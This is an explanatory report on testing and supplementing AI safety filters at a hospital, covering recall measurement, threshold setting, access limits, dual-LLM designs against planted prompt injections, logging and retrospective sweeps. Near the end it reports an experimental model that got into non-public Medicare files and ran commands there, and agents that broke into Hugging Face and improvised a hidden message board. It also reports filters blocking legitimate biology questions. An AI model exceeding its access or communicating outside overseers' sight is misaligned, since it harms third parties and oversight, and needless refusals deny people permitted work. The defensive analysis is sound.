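Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) show how to do this at scale in *ExpGuard*. They collected 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law, and used a language model to write harmful and harmless prompts around them. Three language models from different developers then sorted the prompts into categories. Specialists in each field annotated the final test set of 2,275 cases. Because the same terms are used for harmful and harmless prompts, a filter can't pass the test by flagging every prompt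 that contains a word like "overdose".

The researchers kept a case only if at least two of the three models chose exactly the same category, which removed 4.8 percent of the specialist material. This step produces clean labels but suits a deployer less well, because filters often misclassify the cases on which good judges disagree. A hospital should keep such cases, have two clinicians settle the label, and report the results for those cases separately.

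The deployer can draw the categories from its own rules, as Kang and colleagues derived more than 400 categories from about 150 published policies. The hospital already separates patients in danger from planted instructions, and would benefit from dividing both further. It could divide patients in danger into those who state an emergency outright, those who mention it in passing, and those whose message also contains reassuring test results. For each category, the hospital should report the number of cases, the number caught and the recall.

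The next step is to set the threshold using local harmless traffic. Jacob and colleagues start from the false alarm rate because planted instructions are so rare. They choose a rate the deployer can tolerate, find the threshold that produces it, and only then check recall.

Suppose the hospital decides it can handle 10 false alarms a day, a rate of 0.1 percent. It runs the filter over 10,000 recent messages and sorts them by score. Staff read down from the highest score, set the real threats aside, and place the threshold at the score of the tenth harmless message. They have to read the messages because about 20 of the 10,000 are threats. If staff counted threats among the ten, the threshold would be too high and the filter would miss more threats. The hospital then runs its test cases at the new threshold and records the recall in each category.

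The hospital should not share the test cases with the vendor, because if the vendor trains the filter on them, the next result will be meaningless. The hospital should also repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the filter or the messages change, for example after a new online form goes live.

### What a perfect score allows

Suppose the filter catches all 300 test cases in which a patient is in danger. That doesn't mean it never misses one. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of catching 300 cases in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At a miss rate of 1 percent, this chance is about 5 percent, so a perfect result is just barely believable. Statisticians turn this into the rule of three:

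highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases, when there were no misses

If a filter misses none of the n cases in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no misses in 300 cases, the miss rate could still be 1 percent. With none in 100 cases it could be 3 percent, and with none in 30 it could be about 10 percent.

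In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) found that some filters for robot instructions flagged none of 51 harmful instructions. They note that the true rate of flagging could still be as high as 7 percent. The rule of three gives 6 percent (3 divided by 51). Their figure matches a slightly stricter calculation, which allows a 2.5 percent chance of error on each side and uses about 3.7 instead of 3.

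Small categories can also make a filter look worse than it is. On rules from the California bar, Kang and colleagues found that Granite Guardian 3B caught 93 percent of the threats in one category and none in another. The published rates for the second category are multiples of one fifth, which suggests that it had only five threats. A filter with a true recall of 45 percent would miss all five about one time in twenty. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the rule of three is too rough for numbers this small.) The result is a good reason to write more cases of that kind before deciding whether to reject the filter.

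The rule also holds only if the cases are independent and resemble live threats. Thirty patient stories with ten rewordings each make 300 messages but provide little more information than 30 cases. Karne and Balaji had 175 robot runs at each level of explicitness, with each of 35 stories repeated in five starting positions. They rightly based their margins of error on the stories.

### Checking the messages that the filter passed

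A local test covers only the threats its writers thought of. To find others, staff have to read messages that the filter labelled harmless.

Many deployers check only the alerts, because threats are easy to find there. With OpenAI's filter, the hospital's staff would read about 875 alerts in 30 days and confirm 276 threats. The filter would also miss 324 threats, none of which would appear in the records. The staff would know only about the threats the filter caught, so its recall would appear to be 100 percent. Statisticians call this verification bias, which arises whenever a test's result determines which cases people check.

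Staff can measure what the filter misses by reading a random sample of unflagged messages. Suppose they read 200 a day. OpenAI's filter leaves about 9,971 messages unflagged each day, and 10.8 of them carry a threat, so a sample of 200 contains 0.22 missed threats on average. Staff would find one about every 4.6 days. Anyone who finds a patient in danger should act at once, but sampling at this rate will help very few patients directly.

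The sample also needs the right weight in the calculation. In 30 days, staff read 6,000 unflagged messages and find about 6.5 misses. It would be wrong to add these to the 276 confirmed threats and conclude that recall is 98 percent, because staff read every flagged message but only one in 50 of the rest. Each miss in the sample therefore stands for about 50:

estimated misses = 6.5 × (9,971 ÷ 200) ≈ 324

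estimated recall = 276 ÷ (276 + 324) = 46 percent

One month of sampling gives only a rough estimate of recall. If staff found 6 misses, the estimate would be 48 percent, but the 95 percent range would run from about 30 to 72 percent. Three or four months of sampling would narrow that range considerably.

A good filter is harder to check in this way. With Llama Guard, reviewing the same 200 messages a day would turn up one miss about every five and a half months, so a month without any misses is likely. By the rule of three, finding no misses in 6,000 messages means that up to 1 in 2,000 unflagged messages could still be a miss, which is 4.6 a day when about 9,240 messages go unflagged. Since the filter catches 19.7 threats a day, the clean month shows only that its recall is probably above 81 percent. The rule of three limits the miss rate directly only when all the cases are threats, and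 nearly all unflagged messages are harmless.

Staff can find more misses for the same effort by sampling messages more heavily in some score ranges than in others. The woman's message scored 0.20 against a threshold of 0.50, and messages in that range probably contain more threats than those near zero. The hospital could take half of the daily sample from scores above 0.20, then adjust its estimate of misses for the share of each group that staff read. It should always sample some of the lowest scores too, because a blind spot consists of threats that the filter scores low.

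The people who read the sample also make mistakes. In Karne and Balaji's study, human annotators recognised harmful intent in 82 percent of the instructions that only implied it, and saw harm in 10 percent of the harmless ones. Nurses reading patient messages have a different task, but they may also raise false alarms. A nurse who did so at the same rate would report about 20 threats in each day's sample of 200, when the true number is about one every 4.6 days. A second clinician should therefore confirm every reported miss before it enters the calculation. If reviewers overlook a fifth of the misses, the true number is a quarter higher than their count.

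### Estimating the total from two searches

Another method, capture-recapture, needs only two separate searches for the same threats, rather than a random sample. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch carry the mark.

The hospital compares two searches for threats, one by the filter and one by staff. Staff come across threats in their ordinary work, for example when they read a patient's messages before an appointment, and they do not see the filter's labels. In 30 days, the filter finds 276 threats and staff find 120, including 55 that the filter also finds.

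The filter therefore caught 55 of the 120 threats that staff found without its help, or 46 percent. If it caught the same share of all threats, then 276 is 46 percent of the total:

estimated total = (276 × 120) ÷ 55 ≈ 602

Together, the two searches found 341 different threats, and both missed an estimated 261 more. The estimated total of about 602 is close to the true total, which is 600 in this invented example. Chance alone could easily move the overlap between the searches by ten in either direction, which would put the estimate between about 510 and 740.

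The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but they seldom are. A patient who writes "I think I'm having a heart attack" is easy for both the filter and a nurse to spot, while both may miss a vague last line in a message. Suppose the overlap is 80 because both find the easy cases. The estimated total drops to 414, and the filter's recall appears to be 67 percent when it is 46 percent. The hospital would believe that both searches had missed only 98 threats, when the true number is 284.

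For example, suppose 300 of the 600 threats are obvious and 300 are subtle. The filter catches 225 obvious threats and 51 subtle ones, while staff find 102 obvious threats and 18 subtle ones. Even if the two searches are unrelated within each group, both will find about 77 of the same obvious threats and 3 of the same subtle ones, or 80 in total. Estimating each group separately would correctly give about 300 for each, so the hospital should sort the threats by kind and difficulty before it calculates. However, an overlap of only 3 makes the estimate for subtle threats very unstable, and those are the threats the hospital most needs to count.

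The estimate will instead be too high if staff concentrate on messages that the filter tends to miss, because the overlap shrinks. If staff read only unflagged messages, the overlap is zero and the formula cannot give an estimate. The daily sample of 200 unflagged messages therefore cannot serve as the second search.

If the hospital can sample messages at random, it should trust that result more than a capture-recapture estimate, because chance determines which messages staff read. Capture-recapture is still useful as a check and for records that staff already keep. When both of its searches are more likely to find easy cases, as is usual, the hospital should treat the estimate as a minimum.

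### When to recalibrate or replace the filter

The hospital should use a compensating control only for misses it cannot prevent more simply, so it should first check whether a different threshold or a different filter would prevent them.

Karne and Balaji's experiment shows how much a new threshold can achieve. They gave a simulated kitchen robot instructions that paired an ordinary task with a harmful reason, which was implied, stated as fact or announced bluntly. Three filters screened the instructions, and each filter's threshold was first set so that it flagged 1 percent of 10,000 harmless chat messages. At those settings, the filters flagged at least 92 percent of the blunt instructions but no more than 6 percent of those that implied the harm. The researchers then set new thresholds using 71 harmless robot instructions. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot completed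 the harmful task and the filter raised no alarm.

| Filter | Kind of harm | Chat threshold | Local threshold, 2.8% false alarms | Local threshold, 9.9% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Stated as fact | 66% | 14% | 11% |
| WildGuard | Stated as fact | 97% | 31% | 6% |
| Qwen3Guard | Stated as fact | 94% | 19% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Implied | 87% | 70% | 62% |
| WildGuard | Implied | 95% | 50% | 13% |
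| Qwen3Guard | Implied | 95% | 61% | 33% |

Local thresholds fixed most of the problem when the instruction stated the harm. The filters had already scored these instructions higher than harmless ones, but the original thresholds were too high for robot instructions. When the harm was implied, the scores of harmful and harmless instructions overlapped more. At false alarm rates of 1.4 to 2.8 percent, between 50 and 90 percent of the runs with implied harm still went through, and stopping more of them required far more false alarms. At the hospital, a false alarm rate of 9.9 percent would mean almost 1,000 needless alerts a day.

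The exact percentages are uncertain because 71 harmless instructions are too few to set a threshold reliably. At the strictest local setting, a single instruction determined the threshold, and the 95 percent range for Qwen3Guard on stated harm ran from 5 to 98 percent. The hospital has thousands of harmless messages a day and can set its threshold much more precisely. Instructions for kitchen robots also differ greatly from patient messages, but the pattern probably carries over. A message such as "My chest has felt tight since breakfast" implies danger without stating it, and a new threshold may do little to help the filter catch such messages.

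If the threats in a category mostly score higher than harmless messages on the hospital's local test but fall below the threshold, the hospital should recalibrate the filter. If the scores overlap heavily, it should try another filter.

Operators can also use known threats to set a threshold that guarantees a maximum miss rate. If the filter flags everything that scores at or above the lowest-scoring of 99 known threats, it will miss the next threat with a probability of at most 1 percent, since each of the 100 is equally likely to have the lowest score. Ray (2026) explains in *What Can Be Enforced?* that such guarantees hold only if the known threats resemble the live ones, and that sometimes the only way to meet them is to block everything. With fewer than 99 known threats, for instance, the filter must flag every message to guarantee a miss rate of at most 1 percent. Ray also points out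 that blocking can change what users do next, so scores from stored traffic may not predict how the system performs once the filter is active. Patients who are refused, for example, may reword their message and send it again.

If recalibration fails, the hospital should run other filters, including specialised ones, on the same local cases and compare their recall at the same false alarm rate. Choi and colleagues trained a specialised filter on finance, medicine and law, and report that it beat WildGuard, a general filter, by up to 8.9 percent on prompts and 15.3 percent on responses. Their training and test cases came largely from the same process, so the advantage may be smaller at a real hospital.

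A newer or larger filter is not always better. In Kang and colleagues' legal tests, recall was 86.6 percent for Llama Guard 2, 49.2 percent for the larger version of Llama Guard 3 and 65.8 percent for Llama Guard 4. Some of that drop may have been welcome, because Llama Guard 2 flagged many harmless cases, but a firm that accepted each upgrade without testing it would not have known how much recall had changed.

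The hospital should also check what the replacement filter does with the messages it catches. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* reports a test of Llama Guard in front of a model that, on its own, gave unsafe answers to only 1.6 percent of the harmful queries. With the filter, unsafe answers fell to 0.1 percent, but the score for safe and helpful answers fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100 because the filter replaced careful advice with a standard refusal.

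A hospital that knows its filter misses patients in danger should protect them while it waits for a replacement. It can add a temporary control and review it once the new filter is running. A permanent compensating control makes sense if misses still exceed what the hospital can accept after it has tried a local threshold and the available alternatives. The test results then document the technical constraint that the payment-card rules require, and show which kinds of threat the control has to catch and roughly how many to expect each day.

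## Limiting who can use the system and what it can do

Access limits restrict who can send text to the system, how often they can send it, which data the system can reach and what it can do. They can reduce the harm from a missed threat because they don't depend on detecting it. If the hospital's assistant cannot open other patients' records, a planted instruction to copy them fails even if the filter missed it. Every limit makes the system somewhat less useful, and access limits do far more to stop planted instructions than to help a patient in danger.

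### Who can send a message, and how often

The simplest limit is to require a login. A hospital that accepts messages only from registered patients keeps out strangers and knows whose record each message concerns. It can also check each user's role, information the filter does not have, and let the assistant answer a pharmacist's question about toxic doses but refer the same question from a patient to a nurse. People without an account, such as a daughter writing about her father, will need another way to reach the hospital.

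A login identifies the user, who may not have written the text they submit. An honest nurse with a verified account can still upload a referral letter that contains planted instructions.

Rate limits can apply in two places. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, a 2026 catalogue of design patterns for AI agents, puts them on the requests that come in and on the calls the system makes to other software. A limit on incoming requests matters when an attacker needs several attempts. If the filter misses each attempt with the same independent probability m, then:

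chance that at least one of n attempts gets past the filter = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

Llama Guard's miss rate on MedHarm was 1.4 percent. At that rate, an attacker who makes 50 attempts a day has a 51 percent chance of getting at least one past the filter, and a limit of 5 attempts a day reduces this to about 7 percent. But Fomin measured a recall of only 27.4 percent on planted instructions, so a single attempt gets through 73 percent of the time and the limit achieves very little. A rate limit is therefore most useful alongside a filter that is already good. These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. An attacker who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than calculated, and one who keeps sending the same text will succeed less often.

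A patient who writes five times in an hour may be getting sicker, so the hospital should pass messages above the limit to staff instead of rejecting them.

Limits on outgoing calls cap the damage from each threat the filter misses. Suppose the assistant may open at most three records per message. If the filter misses 3.6 planted instructions a day, as Llama Guard would at Fomin's rate, those messages could expose about 11 records instead of the whole database. The cap does little when a single action causes the harm, and it doesn't help the woman with the tight chest, who sent only one message.

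### Which records the system can reach

Least privilege means giving each user or component only the access its task requires. To answer an appointment request, the assistant needs the sender's record and a list of free slots, but not the names of the patients who hold the other slots.

The hospital should limit which records the assistant can open through the database's access controls, not through the assistant's prompt. An instruction in the prompt to leave other records alone is only text, and planted instructions can contradict it. The access controls will block the request whatever the model has read.

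Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, work through ten applications in this way. For a customer-service chatbot, they suggest barring the model from other customers' data for the whole session, or asking the user for credentials when the chatbot tries to act. For a booking assistant, they also suggest hiding the descriptions of calendar events, because other people can write instructions there. The assistant sees only which times are free.

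They expect a booking assistant to remain just as useful when it has no more access than its user. That may be too optimistic for a hospital. If a mother wants appointments for her two children on the same morning, the assistant can open only her own record. The hospital can fix this by registering family links in its permission system, which takes work but is much safer than widening access for everyone.

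Limiting access can also hide important information from the assistant. If the woman has a history of heart disease and the assistant can see only the calendar, it has less reason to take her last line seriously. But extra context can hide danger, as the missing crisis banner showed, so the hospital should run its local test cases with and without the record before deciding whether to give the assistant access to it.

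### The British advice to limit the damage

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He argues that organisations whose AI systems read untrusted text should expect some planted instructions to succeed and design their systems to limit the damage.

SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form that asks for data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by separating commands from data, so that the database never runs what someone types into the form. A language model has no such separation, because it receives its operator's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text and predicts the next token. Developers can mark outside text or train the model to give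 it less weight, but these measures only make an attack harder. David C thinks it quite likely that nobody will ever find a complete fix.

He prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an attacker tricks into using its greater authority on the attacker's behalf. To judge the possible damage, an organisation should ask what an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can use. It should then restrict those tools with safeguards that do not depend on a language model. If it cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

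The advice includes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While the hospital's assistant is handling a patient's message, it should have only that patient's access. If it opens a letter from an unknown clinic, it should have almost none, because the hospital would not give a stranger access to its records.

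David C argues from how the technology works and does not measure how much damage the rule prevents. He also recommends Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' designs, so the two sources' agreement is not independent confirmation. But his argument is persuasive because the rule still works when the filter and the model both fail. The main drawback is that an assistant often has to read an outsider's letter and then act on it, and under the rule it has to be split into parts to do both.

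### Keeping reading apart from acting

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build such a system. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, nothing in that text should be able to trigger a harmful action. One of them, the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two language models. The privileged model can use tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. An ordinary program called the orchestrator passes information between them.

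At the hospital, an appointment request would go through these steps:

1. The orchestrator gives the privileged model a fixed task, to answer an appointment request, without showing it the message.
2. The privileged model asks for the date that the patient wants. The orchestrator sends the message to the quarantined model, which finds the date.
3. The orchestrator stores the date under a label, REQUESTED_DATE, and tells the privileged model only that the label now exists.
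4. The privileged model asks the orchestrator to look up free slots near REQUESTED_DATE and save a draft that offers one.
5. The orchestrator replaces the label with the real date when it searches the calendar.

If the message contains an instruction to send out other patients' records, only the quarantined model reads it. That model cannot open or send anything, so the worst it can do is return the wrong date.

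This protection depends on what the quarantined model receives and what it may return. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that planted instructions can still control the model's output and draw on any sensitive data it has. If the model writes whole sentences for the reply, an attacker may be able to choose them. The hospital should therefore give the model only the message, and have the orchestrator reject any answer that is not a date or an item from a fixed list.

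In a less restrictive pattern, the model commits to a list of actions before it reads any outside content. For example, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the boss. The assistant plans two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss. Text planted in the calendar cannot add a third step or change the recipient, but it can alter what the email says. This protection is too weak for a hospital, where the content of a reply can itself leak confidential information.

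How much usefulness these designs lose depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the dual LLM pattern to reduce an email assistant's usefulness only a little, because the assistant should not follow instructions in incoming emails anyway. They expect a larger loss for a medical chatbot that deletes the patient's message before writing its answer, since the answer cannot use anything that the chatbot's summary of the symptoms left out. They based these judgements on reasoning and did not measure how many ordinary tasks each design fails to complete.

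A quarantined model that may return only a date and a clinic can't pass on the woman's mention of a tight chest. The privileged model never receives that information, and the reply offers her an appointment on Tuesday. The design protects the hospital well from planted instructions, but it makes it less likely that anyone will notice her symptom. The hospital can add a field that records whether the message mentions any symptom, and send every message marked "yes" to a nurse. That field is in effect another filter, so the hospital has to measure its recall too.

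### Draft-only operation at the hospital

A read-only assistant can look things up but cannot change anything. A draft-only assistant can also write text, but a person must send it. Draft-only operation would suit the hospital, because a message that leaks information would wait in a queue until a staff member opened it, instead of going out at once.

For a clerk to review every message before it goes out, the hospital has to remove the assistant's permission to send messages, because telling it not to send them is not enough. The assistant should also have access only to the records it needs (least privilege), since a busy clerk may not notice another patient's appointment in the third line of a draft. If the assistant can't read that appointment, the draft can't contain it. Some attacks hide data where a reader can't see it, so the software should also reduce each draft to plain visible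 text and remove links to outside sites.

Draft-only operation does not help the 15 patients in danger, because the assistant needs no special permission to write a harmless-looking reply. The woman may also wait longer for an answer. A clerk who opens the draft might read her original message and notice the last line, but that is human review, a separate control that can fail in its own ways.

Draft-only operation also takes staff time. If a clerk spends 30 seconds on each of 10,000 drafts a day, the hospital needs about 83 hours of work daily. If half of the drafts are simple appointment offers, the hospital could save half of that time by letting the assistant send them from a fixed template. A template containing only a date and a clinic is safe from most planted instructions. But the woman's message would be among those answered automatically, so the clerk, the only person who might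 have read it, would no longer see it.

The assistant should be able to alert a nurse without asking anyone, but not to cancel an alert. A false alert wastes a few minutes, but a patient could die if a planted instruction made the assistant cancel a real one.

Where draft-only operation is too slow, the hospital can require approval only for actions it can't undo, such as sending records to another organisation. It can let the assistant move a routine appointment by itself, because staff can move it back. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues caution against exempting internal messages from approval, since a planted instruction could make the assistant ask a colleague to approve something dangerous. They also note that checking an action is fairly easy on a desktop screen but much harder through a voice interface. Tired or overloaded people can make mistakes when approving actions, so the list of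 actions that need approval should be short.

### Access tiers for verified professionals

AI companies also limit access, which affects what a hospital or agency can do with the model it buys. Anthropic offers the same model at two levels of protection. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has safeguards designed for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences and is open only to users in its trusted-access programmes. Vetted security specialists and life scientists can apply to use the newer version, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

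Restricted-access programmes are still small. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only cybersecurity programme. Liu, a blogger who describes applying to Anthropic's trusted access programme in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, says OpenAI has a similar one called Trusted Access for Cyber.

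The case for access tiers is that harmful requests are probably much rarer among verified toxicologists than among the public. If the filter used a threshold suited to the public, most of the toxicologists' requests it flagged would be false alarms. Verification lets the company relax the filter for toxicologists and keep it strict for everyone else.

These limits also block legitimate work by people who have not been verified. In an announcement about support for scientists, Anthropic said that its Fable models would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development, because the answers could also help someone do harm. Biologists and chemists had to use its less capable Opus models while the company enrolled the first participants in an access programme for life scientists. The company has since narrowed the block. IntuitionLabs, a vendor, reports that an update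 in August 2026 led Fable to pass roughly 85 percent fewer biology questions to another model. This is one of the few measurements of how such restrictions affect users, and it suggests that many of the earlier diversions were unnecessary, but it doesn't measure how many threats the updated filter misses.

These restrictions are likely to affect public-health agencies. *Considerations for Agentic Research in Public Health*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that in the agency's own 2025 trials, AI research tools were well suited to reviewing the literature on emerging health threats. A filter that blocks professional biology could stop that work. An agency should test its ordinary questions on the tier it has and, if the model refuses them, apply for verification before an outbreak.

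A deployer should also find out what happens to a blocked question. Fortune reported that Claude sent Fable 5's restricted queries to a different model, Opus 4.8. An agency that had tested only Fable 5 would then be relying on a model it hadn't tested.

A hospital can set up its own tiers in the same way, provided each one relaxes only what the job requires. A tier for pharmacists, for example, would allow answers about toxic doses but keep the full check for planted instructions, because strangers write many of the documents that pharmacists read.

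### What verification proves

Verification shows that a person or organisation had the identity and job they claimed when the company or hospital checked, but not who is using the account today. A thief who steals a pharmacist's password also gets the pharmacist's tier of access. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, makes accounts harder to steal, and least privilege limits what a thief can reach.

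Verification also does little about insiders. A nurse who looks up her former husband's record would pass because her account and job are real. The hospital can restrict nurses to patients on their own ward, but in an emergency a nurse may immediately need the record of a patient on another ward. Many hospitals would rather allow this and check afterwards whether the access was justified, which only works if the system keeps a log.

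Checking someone's identity also cannot establish what they intend. A virologist with perfect credentials could ask the same questions to develop a vaccine or a weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases of biological research that could have helped someone develop weapons, and said that it had banned accounts, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* adds that the users had concealed their location and the purpose of their work, and that Anthropic could not determine whether they meant harm.

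One check may also cover several people. Under Anthropic's plan for academic scientists, which does not lift the biology restrictions, a verified laboratory head can add the other researchers. This is practical but relies on the head's judgement about each of them. A hospital that verifies a department and lets its manager add staff takes the same risk, and it should remove people from the list when they leave.

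Even a simple fact can be hard to check if nobody collected it in advance. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the German broadcaster DW. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all users because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. The government later lifted the ban, but Fortune reported on June 27 that the government was still restricting Fable 5.

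A deployer that depended on that model would have lost it for at least two weeks. The US Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the CDC, has since said in a procurement notice that only Claude can meet its needs for drafting, summarising and similar work. In FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, says the notice looks like an admission of dependence. An agency in that position needs a substitute model it has already tested behind the same filter, and a way to do the most urgent work without AI.

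### A law firm and a benefits agency

The right limits depend on how a system is built. RAND's *Considerations for High-Risk AI Systems* describes baseline controls for every high-risk system and adapts them for different architectures. The table gives a possible starting point for two of the earlier examples, the law firm's assistant for writing to the other side and the agency's assistant for benefits claims.

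| | Law firm's letters | Benefits claims |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can read | Letters already exchanged with the other side, and the lawyer's instructions | The claimant's own file, with uploaded documents reduced to fixed fields |
| What it can do alone | Save a draft | Save a draft decision, or register an appeal |
| What needs a person | Sending the letter | Issuing a decision, or marking income as verified |
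| What it cannot do | Open confidential notes about the client | Change bank details, or withdraw an appeal |

The letter assistant cannot reveal that the client would accept $200,000, because it is never given the note. The lawyer has to type in any facts from the file that she wants the letter to include. This is a small burden, since choosing what to tell an opponent is already her job.

Reviewing the other side's documents needs a different arrangement. In the earlier example, one document contained an instruction to describe a group of emails as routine. The firm can use what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the map-reduce pattern, giving each document to a separate model that may return only a label from a fixed list, such as "routine" or "lawyer should read". An ordinary program then collects the labels. The planted instruction can then distort only its own document's label, not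 the labels on the emails.

But a model that processes one document at a time cannot detect that two unremarkable emails contradict each other. The lawyer has to find such connections herself or ask for a joint summary of the documents she has selected, and text planted in any of them could then affect the summary.

At the benefits agency, a quarantined model extracts only an employer, an amount and a date from each uploaded letter. If a letter contains a planted instruction to mark the income as verified, the model has no field for recording that, and only a caseworker can set that status. An applicant can still enter a false amount into the file this way, as he could with a forged payslip. A caseworker must confirm any request to redirect a payment, using the contact details already on file. This will delay some honest claimants who have just changed banks.

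The assistant can register an appeal by itself because an unnecessary appeal wastes only a few minutes of a caseworker's time, whereas a claimant whose appeal is missed may lose her right to appeal. If the agency also uses an AI research tool that reads the open web, it should not give that tool access to claimants' files, because anyone can plant instructions on a web page.

None of these permissions prevents the assistant from treating the sale of a car as monthly income, because it can make that mistake while reading the right file and drafting the decision it was assigned. The error affects up to 60 people a month. If the agency starts with 300 claims a month instead of 3,000, the same error rate would affect about 6 people before caseworkers had compared the first month's decisions with the files. Caseworkers would have to draft the other 2,700 decisions themselves.

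## Logging and finding missed threats afterwards

Caseworkers can compare a month of decisions with the claimants' files only if the agency has recorded what the assistant read and wrote. This log compensates for a missed threat only if someone searches it, recognises the threat and can still act.

A search that runs every T hours reaches a threat T/2 hours after it arrives on average, and T hours after in the worst case. If the hospital searches its log every midnight, the average delay is 12 hours. If the woman with the tight chest wrote at nine in the morning, her message would reach a nurse 15 hours later, far too late for a heart attack. An hourly search would cut the average delay to 30 minutes, but only if a nurse is on duty to read the results.

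Logs help more when harm builds up over weeks. A monthly search could find the benefits agency's 60 wrong refusals before most of those claimants had fallen far behind on rent. Once planted instructions have sent patient records outside the hospital, a search can't bring them back, but the hospital can find out whose records they were and warn those people.

### What a usable record holds

A threat that the filter misses raises no alert, so the hospital has to record every message, with the time and a reference number that links all the entries about that message.

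| Field | What an investigator can establish from it |
|---|---|
| Input | What the sender wrote, and whether it contained a threat |
| Output | What the recipient read, and whether it could have done harm |
| Filter score, threshold and version | How narrowly the filter missed the threat, and which other messages the same version screened |
| Model version | Whether a harmful kind of answer began with an update |
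| User and role | Whom to contact, and whether one account made several attempts |
| Documents read | Where planted instructions came from, and which other answers drew on the same document |
| Actions taken | Which records the system opened, sent or changed |
| Reviewer's decision | Whether a person saw the threat, and what they did about it |

The filter gave the woman's message a score of 0.20 against a threshold of 0.50, so a slightly lower threshold would not have caught it. The hospital needs to store the score when the message arrives, because the vendor may have replaced that version of the filter by the time anyone reviews the case.

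For planted instructions, the list of documents is often the most useful field. If the law firm finds the document with the instruction to describe certain emails as routine, it can look up the summaries that drew on that document and have a lawyer check them. Without the list, she would have to check every summary in the case.

The software that carries out the assistant's actions, such as the patient database, should log them. The assistant's own account may be wrong, and planted instructions can make it wrong. For the same reason, the assistant should not have permission to edit or delete the log.

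Repairs can also destroy evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's account, its security team rebuilt an internal server and wiped a message board that the agents had improvised there. Another team had seen an agent using the board in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not know it existed. A deployer should copy the relevant logs before repairing anything, and keep one list of odd events that every team can read and add to.

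### A retrospective sweep at the hospital

On Friday, a nurse preparing the following week's appointments reads the last line of the woman's message and phones her at once. The filter has probably missed similar messages from other patients, so the hospital begins a retrospective sweep, a search of stored logs for threats that the filter missed.

To search for the new kind of miss, staff first define it as an appointment message that scored below the threshold but mentions a symptom that could be urgent. A simple program picks out messages containing any of a long list of symptoms, including common misspellings, and a language model then discards those where the symptom is clearly old or trivial. Before running the search on real traffic, staff check that it finds the woman's message and several imitations they have written.

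A sweep of the logs can find threats the filter missed because it can spend longer on each message and the people who design it know what to look for. They can also use later events. For example, a hospital can list every patient who came to the emergency department within three days of receiving a routine reply, and read what those patients had written.

Suppose the sweep covers the last 30 days, or about 300,000 messages, and returns 1,500 of them. At a minute per message, these take 25 hours to read, and 72 of them, about one in 21, come from patients in danger. With OpenAI's filter, a random sample of unflagged messages would contain about one missed threat in 920, so reviewers find more than forty times as many threats per hour by reading the sweep's results.

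Nurses start with the newest messages, because those patients are the most likely to still need urgent help. They check each patient's record to see whether someone has already treated the problem. If not, they phone the patient, because a written message could go unread for hours. A patient whose chest pain passed three weeks ago may still need an examination, and nurses should tell them that the earlier reply failed to address the chest pain they reported.

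The sweep finds only the kind of miss it was designed to find. At its MedHarm recall, OpenAI's filter would miss 324 threats in 30 days, and 252 of them would remain after the sweep, including planted instructions and emergencies that patients described in ways the sweep doesn't cover. The hospital still needs its daily random sample to find kinds of miss that nobody has thought of.

The last step is to fix the filter. The hospital can send the vendor examples rewritten to remove patient details, but it should keep some for its own test. Until the vendor delivers an update, the hospital can run the search every hour as a temporary compensating control. Staff then test the new version on messages from the same 30 days to see how many of the 72 it catches and how many more harmless messages it flags.

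A sweep at the benefits agency could start from a single complaint. The claimant who sold her car appeals, and a caseworker sees that the assistant counted the payment as monthly income. The agency then searches for every refusal where the assistant read evidence of a one-off payment. It can reopen the other 59 cases from that month without waiting for those claimants to appeal.

### How long each stage takes: the Medicare portal

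The delay between a missed threat and a remedy has three parts. Detection lasts until someone notices the problem, investigation lasts until they know what happened and who was affected, and notification lasts until the people who can act know about it. Shortening one part helps little if another takes weeks.

An incident in Australia in 2026 shows all three, although it was not a case of a filter missing a message, because OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI had asked the model to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure, and on 18 June (19 June in Australia) it got into non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service,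 a website of statistics from the country's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

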